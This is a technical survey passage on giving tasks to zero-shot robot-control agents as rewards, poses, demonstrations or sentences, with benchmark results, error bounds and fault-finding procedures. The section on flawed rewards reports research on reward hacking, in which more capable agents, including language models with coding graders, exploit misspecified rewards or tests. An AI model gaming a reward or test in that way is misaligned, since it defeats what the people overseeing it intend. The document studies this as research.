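Meta Motivo's results differed more within a form of instruction than between forms. When given rewards, its relative score was 0.89 for standing and 0.87 for walking and running, but 0.38 for jumping and 0.16 for a handstand. When given goal poses, it held a T-pose almost perfectly but never came near a sit-up position.

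An agent can do what the person asked and still earn a low total reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues showed 50 people videos of Meta Motivo and the reward specialists, with a description of each task in words. The viewers judged the two to have similar success rates, although the specialists had collected far more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists in 4%.

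### Why the scores do not rank the forms

The table doesn't establish that motions are the best way to instruct this agent, because the tests differ in more than the form of instruction. The 990 motions are different tasks from the 45 rewards, and they may be easier. Each motion test also starts with the body already in the first recorded pose, whereas the reward and pose tests often start with the body falling or in the middle of an unrelated movement. The agent receives a new vector at every step of a motion, but only one for a whole reward or pose test.

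Dividing by a specialist's score puts the results on a common scale, but they are still not comparable across forms of instruction. Meta Motivo scores higher on poses than on rewards when poses are measured by average closeness (0.69 against 0.61), but lower when they are measured by the share reached (0.48). The specialists also differ in strength, and the one for following motions fails on 6% of them, which lowers the score Meta Motivo is compared with.

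Some of the rewards and poses describe roughly the same thing, so they can be compared more closely. The figures below are shares of the specialist's total reward for the rewards and of its average closeness for the poses.

| Posture | As a reward | As a goal pose |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.86 (three heights) |
| Sitting | 0.73 | 0.61, 0.60 and 0.29 (three arrangements of the limbs) |
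| Lying on the back | 0.69 | 0.44 (legs straight), 0.04 (knees bent) |
| Handstand | 0.16 | 0.06 (legs straight), 0.02 (one leg bent) |

The reward for lying down accepts many positions of the arms and legs, while a goal pose fixes every joint. That could explain why the scores for lying poses are lower and vary so much. The handstand scores are low in both columns, which suggests the agent can't do a handstand however the person asks for one. The two columns use different measures, so they can't be compared to find which form of instruction is better for a given posture.

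### Results on robots

*BFM-Zero* reports results for 24 rewards, 21 poses from its training recordings, 10 poses from elsewhere, the 40 training motions and 175 new ones. It has no specialists for comparison. Instead, it measures how much less well each form of instruction worked on an agent that could run on a real robot than on an idealised one. The idealised agent received complete information about its body and trained with fixed physics, while the deployable one relied on the robot's own sensors and had to cope with varying weights, friction and pushes.

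| Form | Measure | Idealised agent | Deployable agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Joint error | 1.075 | 1.102 | 2.5% |
| Goal pose | Joint error | 1.029 | 1.139 | 10.7% |
| Reward | Total reward, at most 500 | 299.3 | 221.9 | 25.9% |

Motions and poses are scored with the same measure, but a pose's score includes the error while the robot is still moving into position. The percentages also compare a rise in error with a fall in reward. Even so, the researchers had a specific reason to suspect the reward form. They fit each reward vector to a random sample of states, and repeating the fit with another sample can produce a different policy. With a reward for standing still, a few of the repetitions did very badly. With a reward for raising one arm, repetitions on the real robot produced visibly different movements. The vector for a goal pose is computed directly from the pose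 by the backward map B, so it is the same every time.

Reward vectors also worked better when the researchers fitted them to states from motion recordings rather than from the agent's own training experience, perhaps because the varying physics had made that experience noisier.

The joint errors in *BFM-Zero* are similar to the motion errors in Do and colleagues' work, which lie between 0.14 and 0.20 radians. *BFM-Zero* reports much larger numbers because it combines all 29 joints into one distance, while Do and colleagues average over joints. Dividing an error of 1.08 by √29 gives a typical error of 0.20 radians per joint.

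Do and colleagues tested three robots, each with a controller trained to follow motions from task vectors. The controllers were not trained on goal or reward vectors. When following motions, their error was at most 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) larger than that of controllers given the target joint angles directly. Their error in reaching poses was up to 0.032 radians larger than their error in following motions. Over 41 rewards, the three robots averaged 0.51, 0.26 and 0.52 on a normalised scale, with no specialists' scores for comparison.

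These reward scores depended on fitting the instruction to the robot's body. With vectors computed for the G1, the other robots scored only 0.15, 0.23 and 0.18. To fit each robot, Do and colleagues averaged over states from its own converted recordings and adjusted the numbers in the reward. A hand height of 1 metre, for example, became 0.82 metres for a smaller robot and 1.16 metres for a larger one. They don't report how much each change contributed.

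On one physical robot, the motion error was 0.221 radians over five clips, against 0.202 in simulation, and the pose error was 0.268 over nine poses, against 0.235. The reward score was higher on the robot, at 0.562 over three rewards, against 0.508 in simulation. However, 0.508 is also the simulated average for all 41 rewards, so an easier selection may explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues report numbers only for motions. Across seven kinds of terrain, P-BFM's average joint error was 0.11 radians on 40 training motions and 0.13 on 994 new ones, compared with 0.15 and 0.16 for an FB agent without a camera. They demonstrate poses and rewards on the robot without scoring them. In one demonstration, the robot crossed stairs, slopes and blocks using a single vector derived from a reward for walking forward on flat ground, and it used its camera to adjust its steps.

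Experiments with P-BFM also show that a task vector can lose part of a motion. P-BFM receives heading and speed commands alongside the vector. Without the speed command, the robot still made the right stepping movements but often stepped in place in front of obstacles, and its speed error on the training motions rose from 0.25 to 0.41 metres per second. Without the heading command, its heading error rose from 7 to 19 degrees. A user who needs the robot to reach a place may therefore have to specify that separately from the vector.

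### The same tasks stated twice

None of the four studies gives an agent the same task in all four forms, as a reward, a goal, a demonstration and a sentence. Tirinzoni and colleagues come closest in a side experiment with the simulated Walker. They specified each of 42 tasks, such as running, spinning or crawling at a set speed, once as a reward and once as a single demonstration. In both cases, they scored the agent by the reward it collected, as a fraction of an expert's.

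| How the FB agent trained | Reward | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| On undirected exploration | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| On exploration and recordings of other tasks | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| With Meta Motivo's method | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| With a variant of that method | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Which form of instruction works better depends on how the agent was trained. Rewards worked better for agents that learned from a fixed dataset of exploration. Demonstrations worked slightly better with Meta Motivo's method, perhaps because the agent practises on vectors made from recordings. The gap of 0.04 in the third row is about twice the variation between training runs, so it is probably real but small.

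The Walker test evaluates both forms of instruction under favorable conditions, because the reward is exactly the one used for scoring and the demonstrator is an expert trained on that reward. People rarely have either. The study also tested goal states, but on 25 separate poses and with a different measure.

A fuller experiment would start with about 40 intentions described in plain words, including held poses, steady movements, sequences and tasks with something to avoid. The researchers would set a test of success for each intention in advance. The test could, for example, check the simulator's measurements, after people had compared the results of such checks with their own judgement of videos. It must not also serve as the reward instruction, because that would give the reward form an unfair advantage. Five people would then state each intention in all four forms, and the same frozen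 agent would try each instruction from 20 starting positions.

That makes 800 instructions and 16,000 attempts. Meta Motivo needs two seconds to simulate an attempt, so running them all would take about nine hours on one machine. The experiment would mostly take up people's time, which the researchers should also record. They would also need to search directly for the best vector for each task. If even that vector fails, as it might for a handstand, the task is of little use for comparing the forms of instruction.

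### What each form asks for and leaves open

The forms of instruction also differ in what they require from the person giving them, regardless of the benchmark. The times below come from different systems and computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Form | The person supplies | It can express | It leaves open | Time to compute the vector | The person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
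| Reward-labelled states | Many states, each with a reward | Degrees of preference among states, as far as the features allow | States unlike those on the list | About 10 seconds for 100,000 states | The labels and the best-rated states |
| Goal state | One state | A single result | Which details matter, the route and the pace | One pass through B | The goal itself |
| Demonstration | One recording | A movement, including its order if the vector changes over time | Which details to copy, and what to do elsewhere | Under 5 seconds for an average, minutes for a search | The recording |
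| Sentence turned into reward code | A sentence | Anything a program can compute from the state, including stages | Weights between terms and unspoken assumptions | About a millisecond, after a language model writes the code | The code |
| Sentence turned into a video | A sentence | Movements that are easy to picture but hard to define | Details that the video model fills in | About 25 seconds | The video and the matched frames |

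Planning takes much longer than any of these. A planner that Tirinzoni and colleagues tested with a perfect simulator needed at least 30 minutes for a ten-second attempt, and it collected 18% more reward than Meta Motivo. Meta Motivo needed 12 seconds: 7 to label states, 3 to compute the vector and 2 to simulate the movement.

### Checking before the agent moves

A person who can read code can spot a plus sign that should be a multiplication sign, and anyone can see that a goal pose has its arm raised by accident. These checks can catch errors in the instruction, but they don't show whether the vector represents the instruction correctly.

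The vector itself is hard to read. Meta Motivo's, for example, has 256 entries, none with a meaning that a person could look up. Researchers can try to interpret a vector indirectly by comparing it with the vectors of familiar motions. Tirinzoni and colleagues plotted the vectors for clips of jumping, running, walking, crawling and headstands, and found that the vector for a matching reward fell within each group. They had chosen the rewards and clips to represent those five activities, so the plot doesn't show whether the nearest clips would identify an unfamiliar vector, or one that mixes two activities.

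A program could also display the recorded states that score highest under z. In the corridor, this would show that a vector meant for cell 1 gives cell 2 a higher score. None of the four studies tests how many mistakes people would catch this way.

Running the vector in simulation checks both the encoding and the agent's behaviour. The vector that passes is worth saving and sending to the robot unchanged, because recomputing it from the reward with a fresh sample of states may make the robot behave differently, as *BFM-Zero*'s reward for standing still shows.

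### Adding reward terms and blending vectors

Suppose a robot is walking as intended, and the person now also wants its left hand raised. They can add a term to the reward and compute a new vector, or they can blend the vector for walking with one for a raised hand. For an FB agent that uses the plain average, these are the same operation. The vector is the average of r(s) B(s), so a reward r₁ + r₂ gives

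z = E[(r₁ + r₂) B] = E[r₁ B] + E[r₂ B] = z₁ + z₂

The match no longer holds if the person rescales both vectors to the standard length before adding them, because this changes the balance between the two rewards. It also fails with the exponential weighting that Meta Motivo uses. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and the combined reward is their average. A state that meets both conditions then has weight 1 × e¹⁰, while a state that meets only one has weight 0.5 × e⁵, which is about 300 times smaller. In an equal blend of the two separate vectors, a state that meets both conditions counts about twice as much as a state that meets one. Combining the rewards first therefore puts far more emphasis on walking with the hand up, rather than doing just one of the two, than blending the vectors does.

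Even an exact sum of vectors may not produce a mixture of behaviours. In the corridor with two features, the vectors for the right and left ends are (0.2, 0.283) and (0.2, -0.283). A person who wants the agent to stop in cell 1, three quarters of the way along, might blend them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The result, (0.2, 0.141), is the vector that the regression gave for cell 1, and it again sends the agent to the right-hand end. With any unequal weights, the agent goes to the end whose vector has the larger weight.

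On real tasks, the evidence is better for combined rewards than for blended vectors. Tirinzoni and colleagues combined walking forward with each of nine arm positions, using a weighted average of the two rewards. Meta Motivo collected 74% of the specialists' reward on average, ranging from 59% with only the left hand high to 87% with both hands high. But an agent can earn part of the combined reward by walking and ignoring its arms. Holding both hands at medium height earned only 33% of a specialist's reward while standing, but 78% while walking. The walking term may account for much of that rise, so the combined score doesn't show how often the agent did both.

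Eight of *BFM-Zero*'s 24 rewards combine moving or turning with an arm position, but the paper reports their results only as part of the overall average. The paper also shows the real robot walking backwards with an arm raised.

For blended vectors, both groups show pictures or videos but report no success rates. Tirinzoni and colleagues moved gradually from one reward's vector to another's and saw the behaviour change smoothly. The blends "often combine the two original tasks", for example by running with the left hand up. They chose pairs of rewards that were loose enough to be compatible, so the result is little evidence about pairs that compete for the same limbs. *BFM-Zero* follows an arc between two vectors of equal length and shows the behaviour at the midpoint, which has the same direction as their plain average. The intermediate movements look sensible, but a convincing test would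 check each of the two tasks separately over many blends and compare the results with those for a combined reward.

Do and colleagues use blends for a more modest purpose, which is to move a robot from one pose to another. They shift gradually between the vectors for the two poses and report smooth transitions with no falls. Here, the intermediate vectors only have to keep the robot upright.

Changing a number in the reward is another way to edit it. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked Meta Motivo to stand with its right foot above 0.5 metres, and then above 1.2 metres. The higher position would have satisfied both rewards, but the agent lifted its foot to a different height for each. It also ran forwards when the reward specified only speed, probably because most people in its training recordings run forwards. This tendency saves users from spelling out the obvious, but it may make unusual behaviour,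 such as running sideways, harder to get.

When no change to the instruction helps, a search can edit the vector directly. In *BFM-Zero*, the G1 had to stand on one leg with an extra 4 kilograms on its torso. It lost its balance within five seconds when given the vector for the goal pose. Twenty rounds of trial and error in simulation produced a vector that kept the real robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The search left the network's weights unchanged, but it needed its own reward for keeping the foot off the ground, so the person had to specify the task again as a reward.

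## How errors in the instruction combine with errors in the agent

A better task vector was enough to keep BFM-Zero's robot balanced on one leg, but Meta Motivo did not produce a good handstand from either a reward or a goal pose. To tell such cases apart, it helps to know how much harm errors in the instruction and in the agent can each do, and how one changes the effect of the other.

### One intention, three stages

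Suppose a person wants the corridor agent to stop in cell 1 but puts the reward in cell 2 by mistake. The wanted reward r* is 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, while the stated reward r is 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. With two features, the represented reward r̂ = φ·z rises in a straight line from -0.2 to 0.6.

If two rewards differ by at most ε in every state, a policy's discounted total changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ... = ε/(1 − γ) when one replaces the other. Replacing r* with r̂ can do this damage twice, by undervaluing the best behaviour and by overvaluing what the agent does instead. This gives

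value lost ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × max|r* − r̂| + (agent's shortfall on r̂)

The gap between r* and r̂ is at most the gap between r* and r plus the gap between r and r̂, so

value lost ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × max|r* − r| + 2/(1 − γ) × max|r − r̂| + (agent's shortfall on r̂)

The terms measure statement error, encoding error and agent error, in that order. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier 2/(1 − γ) is 20. The table applies the bound to two agents that start in the middle, a badly trained one that stops one cell short of the end and a well-trained one that reaches it.

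| | Badly trained agent | Well-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Statement term | 20 | 20 |
| Encoding term | 8 | 8 |
| Agent term | 1.8 | 0 |
| Bound on the value lost | 29.8 | 28 |
| Value actually lost | 0 | 9 |

Better training lowers the bound but raises the actual loss from 0 to 9. The badly trained agent stops in cell 1, where the person wanted it, because its mistake cancels the person's. The bound is still correct, since it only limits the worst-case loss, but it adds the errors and so doesn't account for them cancelling.

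The derivation also assumes that some reward r* expresses what the person wants. This assumption fails when the person wants a sequence of steps, unless the state includes a memory of the earlier steps.

### What the published bounds contain

Di Ventura and colleagues start from the stated reward, so their bounds cover only encoding and agent error. Their bound for universal successor features has the same encoding term as above, plus a term for errors in the forecasts ψ. An agent that chooses from a library of stored policies has one more term:

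2/(1 − γ) × (largest length of φ) × (distance from z to the nearest stored task's weights)

This is their inference error, which this report calls agent error because even a perfect vector may have no matching policy in the library.

Small forecasting errors can also cause much larger losses. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the correct action values are 10 and 9.9, so errors of 0.06 in opposite directions reverse their order. The agent then takes 0.9 every time and loses a total of 1 in discounted reward. The paper's appendix gives the forecasting term as the length of z times the largest error in ψ. If each option has its own feature, that is only about 0.08 here. The term should also be multiplied by 2/(1 − γ).

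The FB bound has no separate reward term. Instead, it contains the factorisation defect, which is the total difference between the successor measure and its approximation by F and B. The multiplier is

(3/(1 − γ) + 1) × (largest reward)

which is 31 in the corridor. The agent has 10 units of discounted time to spend, so a defect of just 0.33 units pushes the bound above 10, the most that any policy could lose.

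FB agents still suffer from rewards outside their span. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, derive what the usual value estimate F·z leaves out. Once F has settled at a stationary point of its training loss,

Q − F·z = sum over states of M × (r − r̂)

In the corridor with the reward in cell 2, moving right from the middle has a true value of 9 and an estimated value of 5.8. The agent spends 1 unit of time in cell 1, where r − r̂ is -0.4, and 9 units in cell 2, where it is 0.4. Multiplying each error by the time spent in that cell and adding the results gives 3.2, the difference between the two values. Because r − r̂ is uncorrelated with every feature, replacing M in this formula with its approximation error gives the same result. The error in the value is therefore a product of two errors, and it is zero if either the reward or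 the successor measure is represented exactly.

### When an exact FB representation exists

The factorisation defect can vanish only if the lists are long enough. The minimum length that Zheng and colleagues prove, fifteen for the corridor, comes from the rank of the successor measure. With finitely many states, the successor measure is a table with a row and a column for each state-action pair. This table has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, whereas a product of F and B with d numbers per list has rank at most d. (If B encodes states alone, five numbers are enough.)

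An agent can still behave correctly when its lists are too short, and training can fail even when they are long enough. Zheng and colleagues trained an FB agent for 100,000 steps in an environment with three states and three actions. The error in its successor measure levelled off at about 0.04. Its F also changed when a reward was doubled or had a constant added to it, though it should have stayed the same. Their fixed-policy variant reduced all its errors to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. But it has an easier target, and it improves on the fixed policy only once, which may not be enough to find the best behaviour.

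### Four Rooms: trading one error for another

Di Ventura and colleagues measured their error terms in a grid of 104 cells divided into four rooms, with γ = 0.95. This grid is small enough to calculate the best policies and successor measures exactly. The successor-feature agents divide the grid into blocks, with one feature per block. The researchers then increased the number of features, d.

| Method | Reward error | Approximation error | Inference error |
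|---|---|---|---|
| Library of stored policies | Falls to zero | Smallest | Grows |
| Universal successor features | Falls to zero | Larger, and grows | None |
| FB | None | Larger, and grows | Falls |

Smaller blocks represent rewards more precisely, and with one block per cell the reward error disappears. But smaller blocks also mean more features and more possible task vectors, so a fixed library covers them less well and a single model of all the policies becomes harder to fit. For FB, more dimensions reduce the factorisation defect but make the maps harder to learn. The total error remained similar across methods.

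The growth in approximation error is partly due to the simple models used to predict how behaviour changes with the task, so it may not occur in large neural networks. More generally, richer features can reduce encoding error while increasing agent error, so a better fit to the labels doesn't guarantee a better result.

### Why the bounds do not predict behaviour

Suppose the person correctly puts the reward in cell 1 and the two-feature agent is perfectly trained, so that only encoding error remains. With a largest reward error of 0.7, the bound is 14, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10.

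The actual loss is 9 when the agent starts in the middle and 10 when it starts in cell 1, which it leaves at once. Di Ventura and colleagues also count the reward in the starting cell, so their loss from cell 1 is 9. Adding a third feature lowers the loss to 0 but the bound only to 12.6.

The bound is loose partly because it counts differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour. Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the bound must hold for every such version. Choosing the version that gives the lowest bound reduces the two bounds to 10 and 9.4, which are still almost equal even though one agent fails completely and the other succeeds.

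The bound is loose mainly because it applies the largest error at every step. It is close to the actual loss only if the best policy spends nearly all its time where r̂ is far too low and the agent's policy spends nearly all its time where r̂ is far too high. The bound of Tu and colleagues, which BLS relies on, is exact in the three-feature case because it accounts for which states the two policies visit. But calculating it requires knowing the best policy well enough to measure the loss directly.

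The encoding term can be informative only if the largest reward error is less than half the range of the reward, whatever the discount factor. Sparse goals rarely meet this condition, because short vectors usually represent the reward at a single state as a low peak spread over the surrounding states. Even so, FB agents with plain least squares reached 40.8% of such goals on OGBench.

Least squares minimises squared error rather than the largest error. In a finite environment with evenly sampled states, it therefore minimises a version of the bound that uses the square root of the summed squared errors. This version is never tighter than the one based on the largest error, and it gives 16.7 in the two-feature corridor.

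### Poor features spoil every form of instruction

In the two-feature corridor, trying a goal state or a demonstration after a reward fails would be a misleading check. A reward in cell 1, the goal x = 1 and a demonstration of walking from the middle to cell 1 and staying there all give a vector in the direction (1, 0.71), as would correct reward code or a perfect imagined video. The agent walks to the right-hand end every time, so a person might conclude that it can't stop in cell 1.

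The agent can't stop in cell 1, and the features are also responsible for that. A zero-shot agent practises only on rewards that its features can represent. With only a constant and a slope, every practice reward is either highest at one end or the same everywhere, so the agent never has a reason to learn to stop in cell 1. The poor features therefore cause both an encoding error and a gap in what the agent has learned. Fixing only the encoding would not help, because the agent has no policy for stopping there.

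If two forms of instruction give the same result, that is weak evidence about the agent's skill, since both rely on the same features. Different results are more informative, because if one form succeeds and another fails from the same starting positions, the agent has the necessary behaviour and the second form failed to select it.

### Vectors that the agent seldom practised

Even when the features can represent a task, the agent may have had little useful practice on vectors like the one it receives. Most training methods draw some or all of their practice vectors at random, with every direction equally likely. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that the agent learns little from most of these directions.

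A policy's total reward on a task is the dot product of z with the policy's discounted feature total. For a task to be instructive, different policies must get different totals. Bendib and colleagues prove that, for random vectors of length 1, the average variance of these totals is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ_d) / d

where each λ measures how much the achievable feature totals vary in one direction. Suppose behaviours vary in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average variance is then 0.1 with 50 features and 0.005 with 1,000. Differences between good and bad policies become so small that training noise can hide them. Longer vectors don't solve the problem, because they enlarge forecasting errors by the same factor.

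To fix this, they take practice vectors from the recordings. They add up the discounted features along a random stretch of recorded behaviour, rescale the sum to length 1, and fit a smooth distribution to many such vectors. The agent then practises on vectors drawn from this distribution.

On simulated Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped tasks, the change improved scores by 20% on average and helped in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or more features, agents trained on random directions failed almost completely on Cheetah and Walker, while the new method stayed fairly stable. Mixing random directions back in made most agents worse.

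This experiment isolates agent error well for the agents built on successor features. The researchers trained the features first and then kept them fixed, so both versions used the same regression to turn rewards into vectors and differed only in their policies. This complements Tu and colleagues' finding that HILP agents with 500 features already had good policies for a maze but received poor vectors. Long vectors can cause problems at either stage, and a drop in the score doesn't show which.

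The remedy makes unusual instructions riskier in one respect, because behaviours that are possible but rare in the recordings may get too little practice, as Bendib and colleagues note. Di Ventura and colleagues show the effect of limited practice in Four Rooms, where they used only four practice tasks and compared test tasks at different distances from the nearest one. Greater distance led to inference error for a library of stored policies and to approximation error for FB and universal successor features.

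Unusual instructions are also harder to encode, because few recorded states show the intended behaviour. Encoding error and agent error therefore tend to be large on the same tasks, and averaging scores over common tasks will underestimate both.

### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

A more capable agent can make a flawed reward more harmful. In the classic study of this effect, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the agents' network size, training time, action precision and observation quality, and scored them on the intended reward.

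In one traffic task, the intended goal was a short average commute, but the stated reward was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the car waiting on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the waiting car stuck.

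Five of the nine flawed rewards led to worse results on the wanted reward as agents improved. In four of these cases, behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of capability, so the change was hard to predict from tests on weaker agents. The kind of flaw seemed to matter, since only one of the four rewards that gave the right considerations the wrong weights worsened results, compared with three of the four that used a different measure of the intended result. In the Atari game, one flawed reward encouraged the player's plane to survive without shooting. Better agents also scored more points, because surviving longer took them past more checkpoints.

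*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses geometry to explain why training on an inaccurate reward can help at first and later do harm. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how much time the policy spends in each state, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point in the direction of the stated reward. If this direction roughly agrees with the wanted reward, both rewards initially rise. When the point reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the wanted reward.

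Later evidence from language models is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models exploited a flawed grader in one coding environment only above a certain scale. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding agents show a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although the gap never disappears. A review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), does not infer any general effect of scale, but it cites a comparison within one model family in which the exploit rate rose from 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 to 13.9% for a variant with added reinforcement learning.

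*SpecBench* attributes its result to stronger models being better at working out the intention behind the tests and the specification. A zero-shot agent cannot do this, because it receives only a vector. If the vector represents the wrong reward, greater skill helps the agent collect more of that reward. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore the closer comparison, even though their agents trained directly on the flawed rewards. A zero-shot agent only selects from behaviours it already has, which probably limits how far it can exploit a flaw. Using the stated reward to search for a better vector weakens this limit, because the search looks for the available behaviour that scores highest on that reward.

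### When a weak agent hides a bad instruction

A bad instruction looks harmless if the agent never reaches the states where the stated and wanted rewards disagree. In the traffic example, the small networks never learned to keep the car off the motorway, though doing so would have earned more of the stated reward. The corridor agent also never reached such a state, because it stopped one cell early. These instructions would pass a test and then fail after someone improved the agent.

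Crude features can also hide a mistake in the instruction. Suppose the person wants the agent in cell 2 but labels cell 1. An agent with two features walks to cell 2 anyway, because it can't represent a peak in cell 1. With three features, it goes to the labeled cell and stops one cell short, so the result is worse even though the mean squared encoding error is lower.

However, an agent's weakness isn't a reliable safeguard, because its failures may not keep it away from the harmful behaviour and can also cause damage that the instruction didn't encourage.

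### Better vectors inside frozen agents

Sikchi and colleagues tested whether agents had learned better behaviours than the ones their instructions produced. They froze each agent and used rewards from the environment to adjust only the instruction vector, z. One of their two methods, LoLA, samples several vectors close to the current z and runs the agent with each one from the same starting state for 50 to 250 steps. It adds the agent's own forecast of later reward to the reward from each run, then moves z towards the vectors with the highest totals. LoLA needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

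ReLA doesn't need such resets. It trains a small network to predict the value of r − r̂, the part of the reward that the features miss. It then adds this prediction to the agent's existing estimate and changes z to increase the corrected value.

Across 64 tasks and four kinds of agent, the methods improved scores by 10–40%. After 20 episodes, LoLA gained about 10% on simpler simulated bodies and 40% on the humanoid of Tirinzoni and colleagues. On one humanoid task, moving backwards in a low posture, ten episodes raised the total reward from 48.1 to 247.4 out of a possible 300. The network's weights hadn't changed, so the agent was already capable of much better behaviour on this task.

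A new vector can perform better than the original by compensating for the agent's errors, even if the original represented the reward correctly. For example, an agent that always stops one cell early will stop in cell 1 if asked for cell 2. To separate agent error from misrepresentation of the reward, Sikchi and colleagues ran long searches for z with either the true reward r or the represented reward r̂.

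If training had worked perfectly, the policy for z would already be the best one for r̂, so a search with r̂ would gain nothing on the training data. Searching with r̂ improved scores by about 10–15% for HILP and another kind of agent, PSM, which suggests agent error. Searching with r consistently did better still, which suggests encoding error. When the agents collected new experience during the search, using r̂ sometimes lowered their scores. The researchers suspect that r̂ is less accurate in states missing from the training data.

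The same methods did poorly when Tu and colleagues tested them on OGBench with 20 episodes per task. Their results are averages over five kinds of features and nine task families.

| Method | Uses new episodes | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain least squares | No | 28.7 |
| LoLA | Yes | 27.7 |
| ReLA | Yes | 20.8 |
| BLS | No | 35.1 |

LoLA did about as well as least squares on average, but ReLA did much worse. In one large maze, it cut success from 43.2% to 19.4%. Sparse rewards are a likely reason. If none of the sampled vectors takes the agent to the goal, they all earn the same reward, so the search can't use the rewards to rank them. ReLA also has to train its extra network on very few episodes. Sikchi and colleagues had already seen its performance drop early on, especially when a simulated point had to find distant targets.

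BLS found better vectors for the same frozen agents without any new episodes, so the agents were already capable of better behaviour than the poor results suggested. An unsuccessful search would not have ruled this out, because the search might have been too short or badly suited to the reward.

### Locating a fault

Sikchi and colleagues' comparison suggests a general procedure of replacing one stage at a time with a version known to work and checking whether the behaviour improves. This requires a simulator and a test of success that doesn't depend on the instruction. For a corridor agent that should stop in cell 1, the test is whether it stops there.

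1. Train a specialist, an ordinary agent for one task, on the stated reward r. If it does well on r but fails the test of success, the statement is wrong.
2. If it passes, train another specialist on the represented reward r̂. If this one fails the test, the fault lies in the encoding. If it passes, the zero-shot agent is at fault.
3. For an encoding fault, search for a better vector in the frozen agent. If one works, the features were adequate and the method of choosing z was not. If none works after a thorough search, the features or the agent's repertoire may be too limited.

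The table shows the results for four corridor agents. Every agent except the one in the second row has three features.

| What went wrong | Zero-shot agent stops in | Specialist on r | Specialist on r̂ | Best vector found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person labelled cell 2 | Cell 2 | Cell 2 | Cell 2 | Stops in cell 1 |
| Two features can't represent the task | Cell 2 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | None stops in cell 1 |
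| Uneven labels gave a poor fit | Cell 2 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Stops in cell 1 |
| The agent always stops one cell early | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 1 | Stops in cell 1 |

Three of the agents stop in cell 2, so watching them wouldn't reveal which fault each one has. Searching for a better vector isn't enough to identify the fault on its own either, because the search succeeds in three cases with different causes.

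In larger environments, a specialist may fail because its own training went badly, so it can count as a known-good version only if it scores high on the reward it was given. Training specialists also takes the time that zero-shot agents are meant to save, so the procedure makes most sense for important tasks or repeated failures. When the instruction is a goal or a demonstration, the stated reward is the one the method assumes, such as a reward of 1 at the goal. If a specialist trained on that reward does something unwanted, the form of instruction may have left out an important detail.

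Replacing an agent with a better one can also make the behaviour worse. If a person mistakenly labels cell 2 instead of cell 1 and the agent stops one cell early, it ends up in cell 1 and passes the test. A well-trained agent would go to cell 2 and fail, which reveals the wrong label. People don't normally investigate a success, so instructions that worked with an old agent need testing again whenever a better one replaces it.
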